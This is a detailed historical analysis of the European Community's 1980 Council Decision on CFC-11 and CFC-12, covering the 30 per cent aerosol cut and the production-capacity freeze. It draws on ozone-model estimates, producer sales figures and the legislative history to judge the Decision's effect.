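# The European Community's 1980 CFC Decision: the aerosol cut and the cap on production capacity

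## CFCs, the ozone theory and the European producers

Council Decision 80/372/EEC of 26 March 1980 (the "1980 Decision") was a European Community law on CFC-11 and CFC-12, two industrial gases that many scientists suspected of thinning the earth's ozone layer. It required the nine member states to cut the use of these gases in aerosol cans by at least 30 per cent from the 1976 level before the end of 1981, and to keep their industries from adding production capacity. The Council later fixed the capacity figure at 480,000 tonnes a year, far above what the factories were making, so producers could still increase their output considerably.

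### The two gases and their uses

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. CFC-11 (CCl3F) and CFC-12 (CCl2F2) often appear in documents of the period as F-11 and F-12. Producers make both in one reactor by treating carbon tetrachloride with hydrogen fluoride, which replaces chlorine atoms with fluorine atoms one at a time. The first replacement gives CFC-11 and the second gives CFC-12. Producers can vary their ratio within wide limits but cannot make one alone.

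CFCs were attractive because they seemed harmless, whereas earlier refrigerants were flammable, corrosive and sometimes lethal, as Visionlearning's *Scientific Research* recounts. The American company DuPont, which sold CFCs as Freon, then found that they also worked very well as propellants in spray cans. World output of the two gases grew from 500 tonnes in 1931 to 149,000 in 1960 and 851,000 in 1974, according to *Social and Economic Implications of Controlling the Use of Chlorofluorocarbons* (Kendall, Bevington and Crayston, 1978). This study, which the European Commission ordered from the consultancy Metra, is the fullest account of the European industry at the time.

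Sales of CFC-11 and CFC-12 to buyers in the Community totalled 244,019 tonnes in 1976, the baseline year for the 1980 Decision's cut. The sales figures below come from the producers' returns, and the release times are working assumptions made by Kendall and colleagues.

| Use | Tonnes, 1976 | Share | When the gas reaches the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosol propellant | 176,914 | 72.5% | Within a year of sale |
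| Foam plastics | 42,154 | 17.3% | Flexible foam: within a year. Rigid polyurethane foam: 10% during manufacture, then 4.5% a year |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 20,773 | 8.5% | Gradually, through leaks, servicing and scrapping |
| Solvents and other uses | 4,178 | 1.7% | Within a year |

The propellant in a spray can is stored as a liquid under pressure. When someone presses the valve, it escapes as a gas and carries the hairspray or deodorant with it. In a refrigerator the same gas circulates in a closed circuit and escapes only if the circuit leaks, a mechanic opens it or someone scraps the machine. Rigid foam also holds its gas, in sealed cells, because the trapped CFC provides much of the insulation. At the rates in the table, roughly half of it is still in the foam after ten years.

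Even allowing for this delay, Kendall and colleagues estimated that about 226,000 of the 252,000 tonnes of CFCs sold in the Community in 1977 (a total that includes two minor compounds, CFC-113 and CFC-114) would reach the atmosphere within a year, directly or in equivalent leakage. They assumed that at least two thirds of each year's refrigerant sales went on testing and on topping up machines that had already lost gas.

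Aerosols were the largest source of CFC emissions and among the fastest to release the gas. They were also the easiest use to give up. Propane and butane cost less than CFCs and could propel most products, though they posed a fire risk and toiletries took some trouble to reformulate. Makers of rigid foam had no substitute that insulated comparably well, and owners of existing refrigerators could not readily change the refrigerant. The United States, which banned CFCs from most aerosols in 1978, also left other uses unrestricted at first.

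### The ozone theory and its moving numbers

The case against CFCs began in 1974, when Molina and Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*. They argued that CFCs were dangerous because of the same stability that made them so safe at ground level. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys the gases, so some drift up into the stratosphere, where short-wave radiation breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O3), leaving ordinary oxygen (O2) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a loose oxygen atom, forming another O2 and freeing the chlorine to start again. One chlorine atom can therefore destroy many ozone molecules, about 10,000 according to a summary from Columbia University.

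Ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. The usual rule of thumb was that a 1 per cent loss of ozone lets through about 2 per cent more UV-B, the harmful band. According to the European Commission's *Chlorofluorocarbons on the Environment* (1980), the US National Cancer Institute assumed that the percentage increase in skin cancers other than melanoma would be twice the increase in UV-B, so a 1 per cent loss of ozone would mean 4 per cent more of these cancers. British scientists thought the rule overstated the increase in radiation. They calculated that a 13 per cent loss of ozone would raise the dose of sunburn-causing radiation by about 12 per cent.

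Researchers used computer models to estimate how much ozone CFCs would destroy. The models held emissions at the rate of a recent year and simulated the many decades it would take the atmosphere to reach a steady state. The European Commission's *Fluorocarbons in the environment* (1977) reported an early estimate from the US National Academy of Sciences, and later papers recorded how the estimate changed.

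| Estimate | Eventual ozone loss | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| US National Academy of Sciences, September 1976 | about 7% | 2–20% |
| The same, interim report, December 1977 | 11–16% | |
| NASA, 1979 | 15–18% | 7.5–29.8% |
| US National Academy of Sciences, 1979 | 16.5% | 5–28% |
| British models, in the Commission's review of June 1980 | 11%, 13% and 16% | 6–22% for one model |
| UN coordinating committee, 1979 | 15% | |
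| The same, 1980 | about 10% | |
| The same, October 1981 | 5–10% | |

The last three rows come from the European Commission's *Chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1982). Ministers therefore adopted the 1980 Decision when the estimates were close to their highest, and within two years the central figure had fallen by a third or more. Much of the movement in the estimates came from laboratory work. New measurements of reaction rates had made ozone look more sensitive to chlorine than chemists first thought, and the estimates could easily shift again because they depended on over a hundred reactions, each with some measurement error.

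The British government's scientists had a different complaint, that the American forecasts rested on one-dimensional models, which treat the whole atmosphere as a single vertical column. Such a model has height but no latitude, and it represents all the winds that carry gas upward by one mixing coefficient at each level. In their report, the scientists argued that real ozone loss would vary with latitude and season, so a single global figure might mean little. A column also cannot reproduce sudden warmings of the stratosphere, the changing height of its lower boundary or the large-scale waves that stir it. The results depended heavily on the mixing coefficient, which nobody knew well. The model at the Harwell laboratory gave an ozone loss of 13 per cent with one plausible profile of the coefficient, and anything from 6 to 22 per cent as its operators varied it.

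This was a serious objection to the precision of the forecasts, but a weaker reason to expect a small ozone loss. A model at Oxford that did include a second dimension gave 16 per cent, almost the same as the American figure. The European Commission noted in 1980 that models on both sides of the Atlantic agreed well when they started from similar assumptions. The two governments disagreed about how far to trust the result.

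Measurements could not settle the dispute either. Ozone over the northern hemisphere had, if anything, increased since 1963, for unknown reasons. But the American models predicted a loss to date of only about 2 per cent, and the Americans believed that instruments could not detect a trend smaller than 5 per cent, so both sides should have expected to see no damage in the measurements.

According to the British figures, delaying a complete halt to emissions from 1979 to 1983 would add at most 0.6 of a percentage point to the peak ozone loss, because the atmosphere responds slowly. The European Commission concluded that governments could reasonably accept a five-year delay, but added that five years would not be enough to resolve the problems with the models. That seems to me to remove much of the reason for waiting, since a government that waited would probably face the same argument five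 years later with more CFCs in the atmosphere.

### The producers

European producers had a large stake in the ozone question. The Community's plants made 326,433 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1976, or 41 per cent of world output, though the figure includes a small amount of imports. Producers sold about a quarter of their tonnage outside the Community. They also depended on aerosols far more than their competitors did. In 1977 aerosols accounted for 70 per cent of sales inside the Community and 38 per cent elsewhere, where refrigeration and air conditioning accounted for nearly as much.

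Ten companies made CFCs in five member states. Kendall and colleagues list Hoechst, von Heyden and Kali-Chemie in West Germany; Pechiney Ugine Kuhlmann and Rhône-Poulenc in France; ICI and ISC Chemicals in the United Kingdom; Montedison in Italy; and Akzo and DuPont in the Netherlands. Belgium, Denmark, Ireland and Luxembourg made no CFCs and imported what they needed.

No country had more than two firms selling CFCs, so a published national total would have let each firm work out its rival's sales. The producers therefore sent their figures to independent accountants, who released only Community totals. As a result, although the 1980 Decision set a separate target for each member state, the European Commission had sales estimates for only one country, West Germany, in June 1980.

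The Metra consultants put total capacity for all CFCs at about 422,000 tonnes a year: 125,000 in West Germany, 105,000 in France, 100,000 in the United Kingdom, 60,000 in Italy and 32,000 in the Netherlands. They warned that these figures were approximate and that a CFC plant has no fixed capacity. Some units made several compounds in turn, and their output varied with the compound. Even when a plant ran continuously on CFC-11 and CFC-12, its output depended on the ratio between the two. Any legal limit on capacity would therefore first need a definition of the term.

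On any reasonable definition of capacity, the European producers had too much. They produced about 333,000 tonnes of the four main CFCs in 1977, excluding an assumed 10,000 tonnes of imports, which was 79 per cent of capacity. Kendall and colleagues calculated what would happen if the Community banned the gases from all but essential aerosols. Sales of CFC-11 and CFC-12 would fall to 41.5 per cent of their 1977 level if the ban took effect in 1982, or to 51 per cent if it took effect in 1984, when other uses would have grown further. Plants would then run at 30 to 40 per cent of capacity, and the consultants doubted that most could operate steadily below 50 per cent. They expected closures and thought the companies would need to arrange them jointly.

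Estimates of the number of jobs at stake varied with which workers were counted. Making CFCs employed only about 2,300 people in the Community, and the study expected at least 1,500 of those jobs to survive an aerosol ban. The aerosol industry employed about 43,000 people, and the study expected no more than 3,000 of them to lose their jobs, since most factories could fill cans with something else. Fluorspar mines, which supply the fluorine, had perhaps 2,000 jobs at risk, nearly all in rural districts with little other work. The European Commission had cited a figure of 50,000 jobs in 1977 for the United Kingdom alone, but this included everyone with a direct or indirect connection to making or using the gases, so it is a poor guide to how many people a restriction would put out of work.

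### How the Community made law

The European Commission, the Community's executive, drafted proposals, and the Council, made up of a minister from each national government, decided whether to adopt them. The European Parliament gave an opinion but could not block a measure of this kind. In August 1977, the Commission proposed that the Council recommend more research, a search for substitutes, fewer leaks and no further increase in capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12.

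Under Article 189 of the Community's founding treaty, a decision was binding in every part on those it addressed, while a recommendation had no legal force. The 1980 Decision addressed the member states, so the duty fell on governments and not directly on Hoechst or ICI. Each government had to decide how to comply, whether by passing a law or reaching an agreement with its industry. If a government failed to comply, the Commission could take it to the Court of Justice.

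The 1957 treaty had no chapter on the environment. Article 235 let the Council take the necessary measures where the treaty gave the Community an objective but no specific power to act, provided every government agreed. The drafters required unanimity because the article let the Community go beyond the powers that the states had expressly given it. Any one of the nine governments could therefore block a proposal on CFCs, so a measure had to be mild enough for the most reluctant of them to accept. Five of the nine had producers at home. In 1978 Kendall and colleagues thought a plan for very early regulation was unlikely to win immediate and unanimous support.

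### Limits on use, production and capacity

A cap on output is binding if it makes output lower than it would otherwise be, and slack if it does not. For a bakery that would sell 100 loaves a day, a cap of 80 is binding and a cap of 150 is slack. Because this depends on demand as well as the level of the cap, the same cap can be slack one year and binding a few years later.

The effect of a cap also depends on whether it limits use or production. A limit on use restricts what buyers may do with a substance, as when a government tells aerosol fillers to put less CFC into cans. It can cut emissions quickly if it covers the main use, but the factory can still sell the same tonnes to foam makers or abroad. Kendall and colleagues warned that growth in other uses could cancel the gains from restricting one. A limit on production restricts the factory's total output, whoever buys it, so the factory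 cannot make up for the cut by selling more to other buyers. Buyers may still import CFCs, however, unless the law covers imports too.

A cap on capacity limits only what plants could make if they ran continuously, so output can still grow when they are running below capacity. The Metra figures for 1977 put utilisation, which is actual production divided by capacity, at 79 per cent. A freeze on capacity that year would have required no producer to cut production, and would have allowed total output to grow by about 27 per cent (1 ÷ 0.79 − 1).

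Such a freeze could still have limited production in a growing market. World production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 had risen by some 10 per cent a year between 1967 and 1973, and at that rate European plants would have reached the cap in about two and a half years. But the Community's output of the two gases fell in each of the three years after 1976, to 304,238 tonnes in 1979, which widened the gap between actual production and a capacity cap.

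## How the Council came to the Decision of March 1980

### The capacity freeze before the aerosol target

The freeze on capacity is older than the aerosol target. In January 1977 the Commission called national experts to Brussels to work towards a policy on CFCs, and a Council working party met in February and April to agree a common position. The Commission took that position to Washington at the end of April, where the US Environmental Protection Agency had gathered the main producing and consuming countries. Most delegations found the evidence worrying but incomplete, and wanted to discuss it again in the second half of 1978. In August 1977 the Commission turned the common position into its draft recommendation. It published production figures with the draft but no capacity figures, and did not explain why it proposed freezing capacity rather than output or sales.

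Members of the European Parliament thought the draft too weak. Jahn (1977), in *Report drawn up on behalf of the Committee on the Environment*, pointed out that governments rarely followed Community recommendations. He asked for a directive, a type of law that binds governments to a result but lets them choose the method, and his committee agreed unanimously. The committee also wanted measures aimed at banning CFCs as aerosol propellants, and proposed adding to the capacity clause a prohibition on any new product that endangered health. It had a commercial reason to favour regulation as well. US regulators had already proposed to end most aerosol uses, and the committee expected American companies to gain a lead in substitutes and then a larger share of the world market.

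Ministers adopted an even weaker text. In February 1978 the Commission extended its capacity clause to dangerous substitutes, as Kendall and colleagues report, but the Council left the extension out. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Resolution of 30 May 1978 on fluorocarbons in the environment* (1978) was a political statement without legal force. Ministers called for cooperation on research, more work on alternatives and an end to leaks. They wrote that "all appropriate measures should be taken" to prevent an increase in capacity but did not say who should take them, whereas the Commission had addressed its draft to the member states. They relied on the scientific data of April 1977 and promised to re-examine the subject before the end of 1978. They also acknowledged that some member states were considering rules of their own.

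Several governments outside the Community had already gone further. In March 1978 US agencies published a timetable that required companies to stop making CFCs for non-essential aerosols in October and stop filling cans with them in December. From April 1979 nobody could put such cans into interstate commerce. Canadian aerosol companies had reportedly halved their CFC use by the end of 1977, and the Canadian government planned to ban CFCs in hairsprays, deodorants and antiperspirants from the same day in April 1979. Sweden had adopted a ban that would take effect during 1979. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the Community, later praised these countries, along with Norway and the Netherlands, for taking or preparing measures on aerosols in its *Prohibition of the use of chlorofluorcarbons* (1980). The Community stood out because it had done less,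 yet in 1977, before the American ban took effect, it already accounted for 48 per cent of the aerosol sales that the main producers reported worldwide.

### Munich and the German request

The review ministers had promised coincided with an international conference that West Germany hosted in Munich from 6 to 8 December 1978. On the opening day the nine member states agreed a new common position. They declared a reduction in CFC use desirable "as a precautionary measure" and said the Community would seek it through a policy aimed particularly at aerosols. They set no figure or date, and added that they were confident other countries would act too.

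Delegates from fourteen countries, including the United States, Canada and Sweden, attended the Munich conference and adopted its recommendations unanimously. In Recommendation III, on political options, they called for a global reduction in releases of CFCs and a "significant reduction" over the next few years "in relation to 1975 data". They asked governments to harmonise their measures to avoid trade barriers. They did not mention production capacity, so the freeze on capacity did not originate at the conference.

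The German delegation proposed the figure of 30 per cent to the Council of environment ministers on 18 and 19 December 1978. People soon attributed it to the Munich conference, although it did not come from Recommendation III. In July 1979, for example, a member of the British Parliament asked about the 30 per cent reduction that Munich had recommended (Hansard, 1979). The delegation asked for a common approach under which member states could cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by 30 per cent from the 1975 level before 1 January 1981. In the first half of 1981 the Community would check whether they had done so and review the science. If the danger then appeared greater, governments would cut further. The Council asked the Commission for concrete proposals as soon as possible.

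Germany had a practical interest in a common rule. Its aerosol industry had already promised to cut its CFC use by at least 25 per cent in 1979. A Community target of 30 per cent would require little more of German companies and would hold their competitors in other member states to a similar cut. But the delegation justified its request with the data and recommendations from Munich, so any commercial motive is an inference from the circumstances.

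### The proposal and the adopted text

The European Commission took five months to turn the German request into a draft law. Its *Proposal for a Council Decision concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1979), dated 14 May, restored the capacity freeze, which the Germans had not mentioned, and changed the baseline and deadline of the aerosol cut. Environment ministers reached political agreement on 17 December 1979, and the Council adopted the Decision on 26 March 1980.

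| | German request, December 1978 | Commission proposal, May 1979 | 1980 Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in aerosol use | 30% | 30% | At least 30% |
| Baseline | 1975 | 1976 | 1976 |
| Deadline | Before 1 January 1981 | 31 December 1981 | 31 December 1981 |
| Capacity | Not mentioned | No increase for CFCs | No increase for CFC-11 and CFC-12 |
| Check on the cut | Community examination in the first half of 1981 | Data on each member state by 30 June 1982 | None |
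| Review of the evidence | First half of 1981 | First half of 1982 | First half of 1980 |
| Deadline for further measures | None | 31 December 1982 | 30 June 1981 |

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 26 March 1980 concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1980) has three articles. Article 1 required member states to take "all appropriate measures" to ensure that industry in their territories did not increase its capacity to produce CFC-11 and CFC-12, and that by the end of 1981 it used at least 30 per cent less of the two gases in filling aerosol cans than in 1976. Article 2 provided for a review in the first half of 1980, after which the Council would adopt any further measures necessary. Article 3 addressed the Decision to the member states.

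The Council's largest change was to remove the check on results. The Commission had proposed that governments supply data on aerosol use by June 1982 so that it could verify the cut in each member state. The Council deleted that article. Governments now had to give the Commission only the results of studies and research available to them, and even those were "subject to considerations of commercial confidentiality". The cut still applied to each state separately, and the Commission could take a government to court for missing the target, but the Decision gave it no right to the figures it would need to prove the case.

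Confidentiality only partly explains the deletion. A national total could reveal individual companies' sales, but governments could have reported the percentage change since 1976, which would have disclosed much less than a tonnage. Kendall and colleagues had also recommended regular monitoring of production and use, with independent accountants adding up the companies' returns, and had expected reporting to become compulsory eventually. The Council could have adopted that system for the whole Community, though it would not have shown whether any one state had complied.

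Ministers also dropped a duty to consult the Commission about the effect of national measures on the common market. However, they brought the review forward by two years. The timing was awkward, because the Council adopted the Decision only three months before the review was due to end and would have to settle any further measures six months before the deadline for the aerosol cut. Ministers would therefore have to choose those measures without knowing whether industry had completed the cut. They had also committed themselves only to measures "as may be necessary", so a government that thought none were necessary could block them.

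The wording the Council adopted was in some respects more exact than the Commission's. The Commission had referred only to "chlorofluorocarbons", whereas the Council specified CFC-11 and CFC-12. This left producers free to expand capacity for other compounds, including CFC-113, a cleaning solvent that scientists also suspected of harming ozone. The Council also applied the cut to "the filling of aerosol cans", where the Commission had referred to use "in aerosols". Britain's total therefore included cans that British companies filled for export but not cans that British shops imported. This made the rule easier to apply, since a government could deal with the fillers on its own territory.

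Neither institution defined "production capacity", despite Metra's warning that a CFC plant has no fixed capacity. The Council did not say how to count a unit that switched between products, or whether a company could modify an existing reactor to increase its output. It also set no baseline tonnage for measuring an increase. A government could stop a company from building an entirely new plant, but in less obvious cases it would have to decide for itself what the freeze meant. The European Commission (1981) later proposed a "precise and harmonized definition" of the term.

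Finally, the Council edited the recitals, the paragraphs that set out its reasons for the Decision. It inserted the phrase "as a precautionary measure", which member states had used in December 1978 and the Commission had omitted. It also deleted the Commission's statement that a reduction in CFC production "has already been achieved". These edits changed no one's obligations, but they made the Decision look more like a deliberate act of caution and less like a record of what had already happened in the market.

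### Whether the new baseline and deadline made the cut easier

Moving the baseline from 1975 to 1976 probably made the target easier to meet, because a 30 per cent cut from a higher baseline leaves more CFC in use. World production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell sharply in 1975, to 742,200 tonnes, then rose by nearly 8 per cent to 799,700 tonnes in 1976. Aerosol filling in the Community also peaked in 1976, at 1,873 million cans, according to the European Commission (1980).

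The size of the difference is uncertain because the European producers' returns began only in 1976. If aerosol use in the Community rose between 1975 and 1976 at the same rate as world production, a 30 per cent cut from 1975 would have equalled a 35 per cent cut from 1976, and industry would have had to give up about 62,000 tonnes instead of 53,000. The assumption is rough because the world total reflects the decline in American aerosol sales in these years.

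The Commission did not explain why it changed the baseline, but there was a possible innocent reason. The returns for 1976 were the first reliable figures for aerosol use across the whole Community. The OECD, an organisation of industrial countries, had published estimates for 1974, but these came from governments, and the producers advised against relying on them. Legislators who wanted a target in tonnes therefore had good reason to choose 1976, the first year for which the companies had submitted figures to accountants.

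The deadline has a similar explanation. Kendall and colleagues thought a Community measure would normally take at least three years from proposal to implementation. The Commission allowed a little over two and a half years. If the Council had kept the German date of the end of 1980, companies would have had only nine months after the Decision was adopted.

Together, the two changes still mattered. By the end of 1979, aerosol sales had fallen 22.8 per cent below their 1976 level. At the average pace of the previous three years, the fall would pass 30 per cent around the end of 1980, a year before the new deadline. On the rough estimate above, sales falling at that pace would have missed the original German target by about 8,000 tonnes. The Commission had seen only part of this decline when it drafted the proposal, but nearly all of it had happened by the time the Council adopted the Decision.

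### Why nine governments could agree

Each of the nine governments had a veto, so the measure had to be acceptable both to those that doubted the American forecasts and to those that wanted to act. Britain was the most openly sceptical. Its scientists questioned whether simplified models could predict ozone loss at all, and its aerosol fillers had more to lose than any others in the Community. They filled 563 million cans in 1978, and their output had risen every year since 1975.

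British ministers preferred to negotiate with industry. In July 1979 Marcus Fox, a junior environment minister, said that the government was discussing measures with the trade associations and that he expected CFC releases to fall in the next few years by "perhaps as much as 30 per cent". In October his department published a paper recommending steps in line with those that the Council would soon agree. His colleague Tom King drew this comparison when he reported on the Brussels meeting, and said that the matter would stay under review because the science was uncertain (Hansard, 1979). Britain had therefore accepted little beyond what its own officials had already advised. Two days after King's report, Fox told Parliament that the Community had no other plans to reduce the production or use of CFCs (Hansard, 1979). When another member asked in June 1980 whether the government would limit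 non-essential uses, Fox pointed to the new Decision (Hansard, 1980).

The Dutch government was more willing to act. It had commissioned a study of controls as early as 1976 and had considered warning labels on cans, but suspended that plan. The study gave it reason to prefer a gradual change. An aerosol ban within about eighteen months would eliminate 725 to 950 Dutch jobs, while a ban after about four years, with satisfactory new propellants, would eliminate only 200 to 400. The Decision's 30 per cent cut was a minimum, so governments could go further.

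France's position is harder to reconstruct, because the Commission's papers record the country's industrial stake, including some 20,000 jobs in making and using aerosols, but no French argument for or against the cut. French fillers' output had already fallen from 466 million cans in 1977 to 412 million in 1978. This would have made a reduction easier to accept, but it is weak evidence of what French ministers wanted.

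Spare capacity made agreement easier for all five producing countries, because a freeze on capacity would force no company to reduce its output. The Commission had known of the spare capacity since the Metra report of October 1978. The plants could also survive the aerosol cut. If producers had gone straight from their 1977 sales to the 30 per cent target, and nothing else had changed, utilisation would have dropped from 79 to about 70 per cent. Metra had warned that an aerosol ban would reduce utilisation to less than 40 per cent, and that plants would not be viable at that level.

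Ministers also asked for less than any of the plans the consultants had examined for the Commission. Two of those plans were bans on all but essential aerosol uses. The mildest was a cut of 50 per cent over three years, followed by a ban if the science still supported it, and the consultants thought the aerosol industry could adapt to that. In June 1980, three months after the Council acted, the Commission warned that going much beyond the Council's figure of 30 per cent would probably cause social and economic problems for CFC producers and their suppliers, because they already had too much capacity.

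Companies had ample opportunity to press their case. Many of their representatives disliked even discussing possible restrictions with the consultants because they disputed the need for any. The consultants also heard strong complaints that action by one member state alone would give companies in the others an unfair advantage in export markets. This argument against national bans also made a mild rule for the whole Community more attractive than stricter rules that differed between countries. Shortly before adopting the Decision, the Council asked the Commission to report on ways of reaching agreements with the industries concerned. All this shows that companies had access to officials and that some of the final terms suited them, but not that lobbying produced those terms.

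The Decision can reasonably be seen as a genuine precaution. When ministers agreed on it, predicted ozone losses were close to their highest, but nobody had measured any loss, and the Community's largest aerosol producer distrusted the models. The Council still legally required every member state to reduce the main use of the gases. A capacity freeze could also make sense as a precaution, even when plants were partly idle. World production had grown rapidly until 1973 and had just recovered from a slump when the Commission first proposed the freeze in 1977. If rapid growth had returned, the freeze would have stopped companies from investing in new plants that they would then have had a strong reason to protect from later cuts.

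The Decision can be seen as protecting industry because no producer had to make less CFC if it could sell more to foam makers or abroad. The freeze on each country's capacity also favoured established producers over newcomers, since a company building a first plant in Denmark or Ireland would have added to national capacity. That advantage was probably small, because few investors would enter a market with so much spare plant. The loss of the verification article is stronger evidence, because the obligation would have been easy to meet and would have exposed any state that missed its target.

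In a paper available from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the Community described its policy as a balance between preventive action and the effect on industry and employment. The aerosol cut fits that description fairly well, even though sales were already falling. The capacity freeze is harder to defend as a balance, because by 1980 it placed no burden on producers in the short term.

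The Commission proposed the freeze in August 1977, two months before it engaged Metra to study the industry, and ministers endorsed it in May 1978, before the consultants had finished. These dates make it hard to conclude that officials devised the freeze because they knew it would be harmless to producers, although some governments may have known about the spare capacity from their own producers. When the Commission repeated the proposal in 1979, however, it had the utilisation figures in its own report, and it neither lowered the capacity limit nor added a limit on production.

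## The 30 per cent aerosol cut, 1976 to 1984

The capacity freeze cost producers nothing in the short term, but the aerosol target required companies to use much less CFC by a fixed date, and they met it. In 1981 sales of CFC-11 and CFC-12 for aerosols in the Community were 34.4 per cent below the 1976 level. The European Commission's *Comments received from the Commission of the European Communities* (1983), a submission to UNEP, lists the 30 per cent reduction among the results of the Council's Decisions of 1980 and 1982. The 1982 Decision came too late to help meet a target for 1981. The 1980 Decision could have helped, but sales had already been falling for three years when ministers adopted it.

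### Sales before and after the Decision

The tonnages below come from the producers' returns. The European Commission published the figures up to 1981 in a June 1982 progress report and the figures for 1982 to 1984 in 1985.

| Year | Aerosol sales, tonnes | Change on previous year | Fall since 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 176,914 | | |
| 1977 | 162,568 | −8.1% | 8.1% |
| 1978 | 150,424 | −7.5% | 15.0% |
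| 1979 | 136,552 | −9.2% | 22.8% |
| 1980 | 126,442 | −7.4% | 28.5% |
| 1981 | 116,139 | −8.1% | 34.4% |
| 1982 | 111,712 | −3.8% | 36.9% |
| 1983 | 113,895 | +2.0% | 35.6% |
| 1984 | 114,657 | +0.7% | 35.2% |

The required cut, 30 per cent of the 1976 figure, was 53,074 tonnes. By the end of 1979 sales had already fallen by 40,362 tonnes, 76 per cent of that amount. The Council did not adopt the Decision until March 1980, so the legal obligation can have caused at most the remaining 12,712 tonnes and any reduction beyond the target.

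Extending the earlier trend gives no sign that the Decision speeded up the decline in sales. Between 1976 and 1979 sales fell by an average of 13,454 tonnes a year. At that pace they would have reached about 109,600 tonnes in 1981, some 6,500 tonnes below the actual figure, so on this measure the decline slowed after the Council acted. Expecting the same tonnage cut every year may be too demanding, since companies presumably converted the easiest products first. If sales had instead kept falling by the same percentage each year (about 8.3 per cent), they would have reached 114,900 tonnes, within about 1 per cent of the actual figure.

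Greece complicates the comparison slightly because it joined the Community in 1981 and its sales were included in that year's total, but the Commission did not publish them separately. If Greek sales were more than about 1,200 tonnes, sales in the other nine members ended 1981 a little below the constant-percentage trend, and a small effect would be possible.

The sales trend also cannot show what companies would have done without the law. They might have stopped converting in 1980 if ministers had not acted, in which case the Decision kept an existing decline going. The sales figures are consistent with this but give no particular reason to believe it.

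### Why sales fell before 1980

A more serious difficulty is that the earlier fall may have been a response to regulation. Companies had ample warning from the proposals and resolutions of 1977 and 1978, and those that expected a rule within a few years had good reason to start converting early. Some European firms also had American parents that were already adapting to the US ban and could pass on what they learned.

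West Germany is the clearest case of pressure without a Community law. Volmer and Konrad (1977), in *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses*, a report for the interior committee of the West German parliament, described intensive negotiations between the interior minister and the industry, which they expected to reduce the use of CFCs in aerosols by about 25 per cent between 1975 and 1979. The committee wanted international measures against CFC propellants only once scientists had proved the gases harmful, so the companies did not face an imminent ban.

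German sales of CFCs for aerosols then fell from 48,200 tonnes in 1976 to about 35,000 in 1979, a drop of 27.4 per cent. Subtracting these German estimates from the Community totals leaves a fall of about 21 per cent in the other eight member states. Pressure from the German government probably explains part of the German decline, but something was also reducing sales in the other states.

Bad publicity is another possible explanation for the fall in CFC use. American companies filled 21 per cent fewer cans in 1977 than in 1974, before the US ban took effect, and Kendall and colleagues attributed part of that decline to publicity about the ozone theory. But in the Community, the number of cans filled fell by only 2 per cent between 1976 and 1978, to 1,837 million, while sales of CFC-11 and CFC-12 for aerosols fell by 15 per cent, or 26,490 tonnes. If the average CFC content of a can had stayed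 at its 1976 level, the drop in the number of cans would have reduced sales by only about 3,400 tonnes. The rest of the fall came from using less CFC per can.

Some of that saving came from a change in what people bought. Personal products accounted for 58.7 per cent of the cans filled in 1976 and 54.2 per cent in 1978. Hairsprays, deodorants and antiperspirants, which contained a lot of CFC, lost share to household products, which often contained none. Publicity may have encouraged this shift, although tastes could have changed for other reasons. The European Commission attributed the reduction up to 1979 to both new propellants and changing demand, and said that nobody could measure how much each had contributed.

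Sales of CFC-113 and CFC-114 offer a rough comparison, because the Community's aerosol measures did not cover them. Aerosol companies bought 5,198 tonnes of these two gases in 1976, 5,261 in 1977 and 5,294 in 1984. If consumers had turned against all CFC sprays, or companies had abandoned CFCs generally to save money, these sales should have fallen too. They did not, which suggests that regulation, or the expectation of it, had some influence on sales of CFC-11 and CFC-12. This evidence is weak, because the quantities were small and the gases may have gone into specialised products that were hard to reformulate.

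The legal obligation of March 1980 did not cause the first three quarters of the cut, and the sales data do not show that it hastened the rest. It is unknown how much of the early decline came from fear of regulation. A similar market with no threat of regulation would have allowed a comparison, but the obvious candidates, the United States, Canada and Sweden, were all moving towards bans faster than the Community.

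### How companies replaced CFCs

Spray cans used CFCs as both propellant and solvent. CFC-12 supplied the pressure. CFC-11 boils at 23.8°C, too high for it to work as a propellant on its own, so companies used it to moderate the pressure of CFC-12 and to dissolve or dilute the product. Companies that removed both CFCs therefore needed a new solvent as well as a new propellant.

Propane and butane were the main substitutes. They are relatively poor solvents and burn easily, and a can with more than 45 per cent flammable material had to carry a warning label that put off buyers. Many companies therefore switched gradually, by blending hydrocarbons with CFCs. CFCs do not burn, so they tend to make a mixture less flammable. Blending allowed a company to reduce its CFC use considerably without eliminating CFCs from any product, which suited a 30 per cent target better than it would have suited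 a ban.

Dimethyl ether was a promising alternative because it dissolves more ingredients than hydrocarbons do and mixes with water. By 1979 Belgian and Dutch companies were using it, while those in other countries waited for more toxicity tests, which the Dutch government was helping to fund. Carbon dioxide cost about a fifth as much as CFCs by weight, and each can needed perhaps a tenth of the amount. But the pressure dropped as the can emptied, and even a small leak could ruin the can. Carbon dioxide was used mainly in windscreen de-icers, which need a jet of liquid instead of a fine spray.

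Propane and butane were cheaper propellants, but a factory needed substantial investment in fire safety to handle them, and one in a town might be unable to satisfy local regulations at all. Its owner could then move that part of the business, pay another company to fill the cans or stop making aerosols. These costs fell most heavily on small firms, and the Commission expected some to close while larger ones expanded. Denmark and Ireland were especially exposed because all their aerosol companies were small.

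Kendall and colleagues had estimated that a ban on most CFC aerosols after three years would cost the industry at most 10 per cent of its annual added value, or 210 million units of account (the Community's accounting currency). With five years' notice, they expected the loss to be no more than half as large. A 30 per cent cut should have cost less than either ban, particularly as companies could choose which products to convert.

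Progress varied greatly between countries. The 1976 shares below come from national aerosol associations and the 1979 shares from a confidential industry source, so small differences may mean little.

| Country | Cans filled, 1976 (millions) | With CFCs, 1976 | With CFCs, 1979 | With hydrocarbons, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 495 | 72% | 68% | 30% |
| West Germany | 457 | 84% | 67% | 23% |
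| France | 455 | Not available | 70% | 25% |
| Italy | 253 | 61% | 60% | 30% |
| Netherlands | 145 | 61% | 10% | 70% |
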